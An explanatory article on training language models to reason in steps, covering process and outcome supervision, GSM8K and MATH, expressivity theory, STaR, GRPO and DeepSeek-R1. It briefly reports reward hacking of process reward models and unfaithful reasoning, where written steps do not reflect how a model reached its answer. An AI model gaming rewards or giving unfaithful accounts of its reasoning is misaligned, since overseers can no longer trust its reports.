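# Step-by-step reasoning and expert feedback in the training of AI models

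## What are step-by-step training and expert feedback on steps?

Step-by-step training means training an AI language model to write out its working before it gives a final answer. In expert feedback on steps, people who know the subject mark each line of the working right or wrong, and developers use those marks in training. Researchers developed both practices mainly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can follow the working.

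### How a language model writes and learns

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing a token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it takes less likely tokens more often, so two runs on the same problem can produce different solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 when their model generated one solution per problem and 0.7 when it generated a hundred.

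The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) that change during training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) started from a version of GPT-4 that had received only this training. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, which makes similar text more probable.

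A reward model is a model that developers train to score another model's output. They can sample many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. They can also use the scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For reinforcement learning, the scores can also come from a simple program that compares the final answer with an answer key.

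### One problem, answered in two ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of written working with a short problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more; how many does it have? Asked in the ordinary way, the model wrongly answered 27. The researchers then put a solved example about tennis balls, with its working shown, before the question. The model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

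The text before the final answer is a *chain of thought*. A *step* is a part of it that somebody can judge separately. The apple solution has two steps. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention, and in the main early experiments each line counted as a step.

Training feedback on such a solution can take two forms. Under *outcome supervision*, feedback depends only on the final result, so the whole solution counts as correct because 9 matches the answer key. Under *process supervision*, each step is marked separately. Suppose a model writes that 23 + 6 = 28 and then that 28 − 20 = 9. The two mistakes cancel, so outcome supervision rewards the solution in full, but a person who reads the steps will reject the first one. When the final answer is wrong, outcome supervision shows that there is a mistake somewhere, and process supervision also shows where it is.

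A reward model trained on the first kind of label is an outcome reward model (ORM), and one trained on the second kind is a process reward model (PRM). Step labels cost much more than outcome labels, which a program can produce for any problem with an answer key. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the marking of steps, so they paid people to do it, which produced PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 marks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used only one dataset because of the up-front cost of recruiting annotators expert enough to judge the working. *MM-PRM* (2025) similarly describes expert labels in general as high in quality but slow and expensive to collect and hard to produce in volume.

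### Why problems with many steps are hard

A long solution can fail at any step. If each step is right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs an error, then the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*^*n*.

| Chance that one step is right | 8 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
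| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that gets 99% of steps right looks reliable on a school exercise but fails on most tasks of a hundred steps. The diagonals of the table also show that a model with a tenth of the error rate can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Improvements that are barely visible on short problems can therefore matter a good deal on long ones.

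*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that with a constant error rate, the position of the first mistake follows a geometric distribution. Under the same assumptions as above, the probability that the first mistake falls at step *k* is *p*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.99, the average position is step 100.

Both assumptions are simplifications. Steps differ in difficulty, and errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads the question may get every later step wrong. For example, if a model fails every step of one problem in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the other ninety-nine, its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 99% of hundred-step problems rather than the 37% these assumptions predict. Lightman and colleagues also multiply probabilities to score a solution, but their reward model estimates a separate probability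 for each step, so they do not need *p* to be constant.

The assumption that errors stay uncorrected was closer to the truth in 2021 than it is now. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that year that models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, and that solutions that went off course soon became unrecoverable. In the 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI researchers listed error correction among the skills their o1 model had developed through reinforcement learning. When a model finds and corrects its mistakes, *p*^*n* underestimates how often it reaches the right answer.

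### The two benchmarks

Most of the early experiments used one of two collections of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues published in October 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included only if the two answers agreed. Every problem comes with a solution in ordinary language and a whole-number answer, so a program can easily check a model's final answer.

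Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. One of the three examples they print appears to contain one. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 cans drunk and 14 left over. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total drunk and gives the answer as 11, so a program that checks answers against it would reject a correct solution.

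MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One of the simpler problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. There is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours, so the answer is seven. The models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the test problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

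Both groups extrapolated the trend of accuracy against model size and concluded that size alone would not be enough. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning would need a model of 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K; their largest had 175 billion, or about 10^11. The estimate for MATH was 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Other methods passed both accuracy levels within about two years. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of a representative set of 500 MATH problems in 2023 by sampling many solutions and using a PRM to choose among them. Later that year, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported more than 80% on GSM8K with small models, using synthetic training problems and a separate model to select among solutions. GSM8K and MATH are now mainly of historical interest as tests of the strongest models. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a move in recent datasets towards research-level problems, some of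 them still open.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Writing out a solution before answering did not help at first. In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their largest GPT-2 model scored 6.9% on MATH when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote out a solution first. They suspected that an early mistake led to more mistakes in the text that followed. Writing out solutions did help on the easier GSM8K problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to write full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the problems, compared with 5.2% for a version that gave only the answer.

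In *Show Your Work* (December 2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced the *scratchpad*, where the model writes intermediate results. To teach addition, they wrote out the school method in the training text: for 29 + 57, 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the sum is 86. On a harder task, evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% when the model was fine-tuned, and from 8.8% to 20.1% when it was given only a few examples in the prompt.

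Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022. Without training the models, Wei and colleagues placed eight worked examples before each question, and the share of GSM8K problems solved more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM was Google's, with up to 540 billion parameters). Most models below about 10 billion parameters did worse with the method than without, which may help explain the earlier disappointment with GPT-2. Scratchpads and chains of thought overlap, but the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them. It describes a scratchpad as a workspace from which later steps reuse stored results, and a chain of thought as a sequence in which nothing explicitly manages the intermediate values.

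Once models could write out useful reasoning steps, researchers had to decide what feedback to give on them. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, using GSM8K. The two methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, but keeping the steps correct required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in May 2023 with a stronger model, far more human feedback and the harder MATH problems, and found that process supervision worked clearly better.

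The current period began in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a post with the same title as the later talk. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), described such models as a specialised extension of the older prompting technique. They learn to work in steps during training, so the user no longer has to supply examples. They are usually called reasoning models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a well-known one, R1, in January 2025. OpenAI has since marked o1 as deprecated.

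### Three separate questions

The claim that such training makes a model "reason better" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. The simplest is that the model gives the right answer more often. This is also the easiest to measure, because a program can compare answers with a key, and most of the figures above are for correct answers.

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so someone has to read the steps to check them. Uesato and colleagues therefore report a separate *trace error* rate, the share of problems with a right final answer whose working contains at least one wrong step. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, in which the task is to find the minimum value of an expression in two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the answer is 8. The model's solution defines *s* as *a* + *b*, goes through several invalid inequalities, and concludes that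 an expression in *s* equals 8 without ever finding *s*. Such cases were rare in a small check by Wei and colleagues, who read 50 right answers from one model to GSM8K problems. The working was sound in 48, and the other two reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had working that was almost correct, with a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step.

A model may write correct steps without having used them to reach its answer. It could reach the answer another way and then write a sound derivation, and a person checking each line would find nothing wrong. *Faithfulness* is the match between the written steps and what determined the answer. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI claimed that the method directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse. That claim is about the quality of the text, not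 its faithfulness. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought emulates human thought processes, but left open whether the network is actually "reasoning".

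## Why does working in steps help a model?

Working in steps can help a model by giving it more computation before it has to answer. The steps can also make a task easier to learn, or connect facts that rarely appeared together in the training text. They don't give the model new facts about the problem, because the model writes every step itself.

### Fixed depth and stored results

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. The network runs through the stack once to choose each token. Each layer can combine information from many tokens at once, but the layers must run in order. The number of sequential operations the network can perform before choosing a token is therefore the same for an easy question and a hard one.

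Some problems seem to need a long sequence of operations. Suppose somebody shuffles five cups a thousand times, and a model has to say whether they end up in their original order. A model that answers at once has to combine all the shuffles within its layers, while one that writes down the order after each shuffle only has to apply the next shuffle to the last order it wrote. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues explain that writing a token and reading it back resets the depth to zero, because the stored result enters the first layer again. With *T* written tokens, the model can carry out about *T* operations in sequence. The tokens have to hold useful results, which fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that replacing the working with a row of dots gave no improvement.

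### What a transformer can express

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes. They studied expressivity, meaning whether parameters that solve a problem exist, regardless of whether training would find them. The number of layers is fixed, the input can have any length *n*, and the answer must always be right.

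| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve | Whether a list of bits has an odd number of 1s |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need memory of about log *n* | No problem known to benefit |
| About *n* | All problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some others | Whether the five cups are back in order |
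| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving linear equations |

To show that steps add power, Merrill and Sabharwal made a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token stands for one step of the machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the usual method: the tokens keep a record of the machine's state and the tape, and the network adds up the past movements to find the current position on the tape. It can then look up the symbol there and write the next token. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work with a limited loss of speed. For *t*(*n*) written tokens, the two results together give

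TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²),

where CoT stands for the problems that the transformer can solve, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors.

These results assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the total text length, which is just enough to represent a position in the text. The imitation of a Turing machine also needs three assumptions that the upper limits do not need. The first is an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that gathers information from earlier tokens), where each part of the network spreads its attention equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. The second is that a token cannot attend to itself, and the third is that the network can normalise a chosen part of its stored values separately. The claim that a model cannot solve the cup problem without steps depends on a conjecture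 in complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

Li and colleagues assumed constant precision, which is closer to the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers in real models. Without steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ that excludes the parity of long lists of bits. With *T* steps, it can evaluate any circuit of *T* logic gates by writing the output of one gate at each step. Their proof allows a different network for each input length, so transformers with polynomially many steps can solve a larger class of problems than P.

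The researchers also trained small transformers on the cup problem and three other tasks. Accuracy on the cup problem was mostly about 20% without steps, no better than guessing among five options, but even shallow networks learned it well with steps. Steps also supply more labels in training, which could have explained the gain. To test this, the researchers trained a network to predict the same intermediate values without being able to read the earlier ones back. The network that could read its own results did much better on the cup problem and the two other tasks that seem to need serial work, so the extra labels alone cannot account for the improvement.

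According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), giving a model enough extra steps always lets it solve more problems. For any reasonable budget *r*(*n*) of at least *n* steps, and any ε > 0, some yes-or-no problem can be solved with about *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps but not with about *r*(*n*). For example, some problems can be solved with about *n*^1.01 steps but not with about *n*. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these problems are of practical interest.

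All these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with enough layers can solve the cup problem for a short list of shuffles without writing out any steps, and Li and colleagues found that deeper networks could handle longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal also think that running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is likely to be intractable.

### What training can find: the example of parity

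The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. It can be worked out from left to right:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the second row depends only on the entry before it and one new bit. The new parity is 0 if the two are equal and 1 otherwise. A model that writes the second row never has to consider more than two values at once.

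A transformer whose precision grows with the input can express parity without steps, so expressivity alone does not explain why steps would help here. The difficulty is clearer when only some of the bits count and the model has to learn which ones. Suppose bits 1, 3, 6 and 7 count in the list above. They are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets.

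Training normally finds a solution through small improvements, using a gradient that indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. In the parity task, however, a model that has found 31 of the 32 relevant bits gives the right answer on only half of all inputs, the same as a model that guesses at random. The gradient is therefore almost identical whichever subset of bits is the right one, so it provides little information for finding that subset.

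Intermediate labels remove this obstacle. If the training data also gives the parity of bits 1 and 3, the parity of bits 6 and 7, and then the parity of those two results, each label depends on only two earlier values. For the first label, there are only 2,016 possible pairs among 64 bits. Over 100,000 random examples, the parity of the correct pair matches the label every time, while the parity of a wrong pair matches about half the time. Gradient descent can easily learn from this difference.

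Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that with intermediate labels, the number of updates needed to learn subset parity grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Without the labels, it grows exponentially. Their proof for learning with labels applies to a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, but they also tested a transformer about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. With 32 bits, it learned the task easily when given the labels, but learned nothing in over 2 million training steps without them. They also proved that intermediate labels make every function in P learnable, provided that the training data contains enough intermediate values.

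Subset parity is hard for a common way of training neural networks, but it is not inherently hard. The negative result applies to training that uses the full gradient. Wies and colleagues note that training on random samples can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point. Ordinary algebra also solves the problem quickly if the algorithm can combine examples freely.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) obtained a similar result for a one-layer transformer designed for the task. They used *teacher forcing*, where the model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps instead of its own. With this method, the model can learn the task in a single update. Without it, an early mistake spreads to the later steps and obscures the useful part of the gradient. They solved this by adding a check that blocks further steps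 while the earlier ones are uninformative, and arranging the steps in levels. With 32 relevant bits, mistakes can then pass through 5 levels instead of 31 steps.

The experiments used 64-bit inputs. A model trained only on final answers learned nothing. A model that generated its own steps, with the correct values as training targets, reduced its error on the steps but never predicted the final answer better than chance. Models trained with teacher forcing or with the added check solved the task. Step labels were therefore not enough when errors in the early steps went unchecked.

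In these experiments, the researchers chose the steps, and their labels gave the model information about which bits count. A final answer provides very little of this information. Training on these labels is more like training on worked solutions than paying experts to mark a model's own attempts, although Kim and Suzuki describe teacher forcing as a form of process supervision. Wies and colleagues left open how few intermediate labels would be enough.

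### Joining facts that seldom appear together

Steps can also help when no single part of the problem is hard to compute. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital but may not mention its climate, which the article on Paris describes. A model trained on such text is more likely to answer correctly if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

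The same idea can be put in terms of probability. Suppose the training data often shows *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, but never *A* with *C*. If *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*),

where the sum covers all possible values of *B*. If *A* makes *B* 90% likely, and *C* has a probability of 80% with *B* and 10% without it, the answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that skips *B* has no direct evidence for this number. In practice, such models tended to give the overall frequency of *C*, as if *A* made no difference.

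To test the explanation, Prystawski and colleagues built artificial worlds of 100 variables, some of which influenced others. They trained small transformers on samples that each showed a few neighbouring variables, and made sure that certain pairs never appeared together. When asked about those pairs, the models were significantly more accurate if they first generated values for the variables in between. This worked about equally well whether the researchers or the models chose the intermediate variables, but generating values for irrelevant variables did not help.

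The benefit of working in steps depended on the training data. Steps gave no substantial gain when each sample showed nearly all of the variables. When samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models could not learn reliable links between variables to use as steps. Steps were also unnecessary for pairs of variables that the models had often seen together, because direct answers were already almost perfect. When samples showed small groups of variables that strongly influenced each other, a model that answered directly needed over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy as one that worked in steps, even though its data included the relevant pairs. These worlds are much simpler than ordinary text, and Prystawski and colleagues consider their findings less applicable to prompts that contain worked examples.

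### Which tasks benefit

If working in steps mainly helps with serial computation, it should make the most difference in mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers.

| Type of task | Average effect of steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | +14.2 |
| Mathematics | +12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | +6.9 |
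| All other types together | +0.7 |

They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while the models improved little or not at all on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

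Exceptions included StrategyQA, a set of questions designed to require several steps, on which 10 of the 14 models improved significantly, and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries, on which 6 did. The small average gain on other tasks may overstate the method's benefit, because a model that writes steps uses more computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining answers to several prompts.

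Researchers have tested why working in steps helps models with mathematics and logic problems. They had models write a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared three ways of carrying it out. Models that answered directly after writing the plan got only part of the benefit. They did better when they worked through the plan in steps, and in most cases better still when separate software executed the plan exactly. These results support the view that steps help a model keep track of a calculation, and suggest that a model with access to suitable software should often use that instead.

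### When more steps stop helping

The 2024 comparison covers models prompted to write steps, but not reasoning models, whose chains of thought are much longer. Its averages may therefore not apply to the models of late 2026. For those models, researchers also ask how much reasoning a question needs.

*Think or Not?* (2025) divides a chain of thought into small units of meaning and measures how much information each one adds. *When2Think* (2026) groups steps into longer "thoughts", each following one line of argument. It treats words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs that the model has changed direction. Methods like these can identify steps that add little. Such steps take time and computation but do not necessarily make the answer worse.

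The smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether longer reasoning is itself harmful. In Kim and Suzuki's parity task, unchecked errors spread along the chain, which is a reason to keep it short. Prystawski and colleagues found no strong relation between length and accuracy, even though their models often generated many unnecessary variables. Both studies used small networks on artificial tasks. In larger models, simply comparing long and short answers can mislead, because harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

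## How is a model trained to reason in steps?

Developers can give a model worked solutions to imitate, train it on its own successful solutions, or use reinforcement learning to reward right answers. Imitation needs a complete solution to every training problem. Self-training needs only the answers and a few worked examples, and reinforcement learning can work without the examples. DeepSeek used all three methods to train R1.

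### Imitating written solutions

For imitation, developers collect problems with complete solutions and fine-tune the model to predict each token of a solution from the problem and the tokens before it. If the solution consists of the tokens *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log P(*s*ₜ | problem, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁).

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. The loss measures how well the model predicts somebody else's text, not whether it would solve the problem by itself, when it has to build on its own steps.

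Imitation can still help a lot, as Cobbe and colleagues found on GSM8K. The main drawback is that the solutions are expensive to produce. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that people cannot write them for every interesting set of problems, and that a program can generate them from templates only when somebody already knows a general method for solving the problems.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that solutions written for human readers often omit reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may not discover better ways to reason. A textbook solution, for example, seldom records failed attempts.

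Developers can also have a stronger model write the solutions, a method called *distillation*. This is much cheaper, but somebody first has to train the stronger model.

### Training on the model's own successes

Zelikman and colleagues replaced most of the written solutions with the model's own. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), starts with a large set of questions and answers and about ten worked examples. They put the examples in the prompt and have the model write an explanation and an answer for every question. They then fine-tune the model on the explanations that led to the right answer and use the improved model to write the next set. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model instead of the latest one, which reduces overfitting.

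This loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. For each failed question, the researchers give the model the right answer as a hint and ask it to explain how to reach that answer. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart", the model only has to explain why groceries would be in a cart at that point. The researchers then remove the hint from the training example, so the model learns to produce the explanation from the question alone.

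They tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Examples in the prompt, with explanations | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
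| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the result almost matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model that was about 30 times larger and fine-tuned to answer directly. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they supplied explanations for only 0.5% of the training problems. They helped more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round with hints.

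STaR keeps explanations that reach the correct answer, so it can also train the model on bad reasoning. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time. Some of the model's explanations asserted, without giving a reason, that the right option had the property in the question. Sampling at a higher temperature made correct answers from bad reasoning more common, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the start, and GPT-2 failed to improve this way even on arithmetic.

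Crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above those from prompting alone, and 74% more likely to prefer them to explanations written by people. Zelikman and colleagues take this second result as a sign of how hard it is to collect good explanations from people, and do not claim that the model explained its answers as well as a person could.

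Self-training is close to reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, training on only the successful attempts approximates the update that would raise the expected reward. One difference is how often developers collect new attempts. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, compared fine-tuning on successful attempts from the initial model with fine-tuning on successful attempts from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, but fresh attempts worked clearly better later, when the current model differed more from the initial one.

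### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's attempts at a task. It may compare a numerical answer with the answer key, or run the model's code on a set of tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still influence the training through the answers or tests that come with each task. They do not have to read the attempts.

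Training then uses the rewards to change the model's parameters. It first calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the attempt did than expected. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually estimates the expected reward with a second model, often about as large as the one being trained. This takes a lot of memory and computation. The expected reward is also hard to predict, because the model being trained may later revise or reject what it has written so far.

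Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, does not need the second model. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. If attempt *i* receives the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or 0.433. A right attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation gives different values when the question is harder or easier for the model:

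| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method only works if the initial model is already good enough to find some right answers.

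Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a solution in the example above contains nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten steps receive an advantage of −0.58, and training makes the correct ones less likely along with the mistake. Training also makes a dead end more likely if it occurs in a successful attempt, where its advantage is +1.73. Kambhampati considers it strange to train a system only on outcomes and then conclude that it has learned something about the process.

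These errors partly cancel out over many attempts. If all eight attempts are equally long and begin with the same correct step, the step's two positive and six negative values add up to zero, so it is neither encouraged nor discouraged. A step that makes success more likely appears more often in successful attempts, so training gradually favours it. But training may need many attempts to separate useful steps from those that merely appeared beside them.

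GRPO can also use a process reward model's scores for individual steps, normalised across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so later errors can still penalise a correct step. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, −1 and −1, the tokens in the first step receive −1.5. DeepSeek left process reward models out of R1's training, mainly because correct steps were hard to define and label and the models were vulnerable to reward hacking.

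Two further parts of GRPO keep the model from changing too quickly. The first compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio of the two moves too far in the favoured direction. The second penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The rewards came from a reward model, so this was not strictly RLVR.

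### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test how far reinforcement learning could go without worked solutions. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. It prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following this format, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

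The reasoning problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. The 26,000 mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but all had a number, expression or equation as the answer. DeepSeek excluded proofs because a program could not easily check them.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the January 2025 preprint reported that scores rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The later paper in *Nature* gives 77.9% for R1-Zero, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. On MATH, accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

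*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how R1-Zero's solutions also became longer as training progressed. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 of training, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek saw this as evidence that the model had learned to reconsider its work, though longer solutions contain more of most words, which weakens that evidence.

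The growth in length may also depend partly on the algorithm. PPO usually penalizes the model at every token for drifting from the reference model, which can discourage long responses. GRPO applies the penalty differently and avoids some of this pressure.

Other researchers saw similar growth in smaller models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B more than tripled in 80 rounds of training, while its responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. But the responses of another model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, often reached the length limit and were cut off, so length alone is not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

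R1-Zero was hard to use despite its scores. It mixed languages within a response, probably because most of its original training text was in Chinese or English. Its reasoning was often difficult to read, and the part meant for the user contained only the final answer.

### How DeepSeek made R1

To make a more usable model, DeepSeek brought back examples and human judgement in four stages:

1. **First fine-tuning.** R1-Zero produced several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were readable and had the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more solutions, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this data.
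2. **First reinforcement learning.** The model practised on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 generated new solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set.
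4. **Second reinforcement learning.** Training now also covered general requests, with reward models that scored how helpful and harmless the responses were.

The first stage is imitation. The third closely resembles STaR, including the return to the original model, but besides selecting solutions by their answers, DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages or very long paragraphs.

R1's conversational style is partly a product decision. Guo and colleagues write that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and that R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero. They warn that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and that it mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers rather than human-like intelligence.

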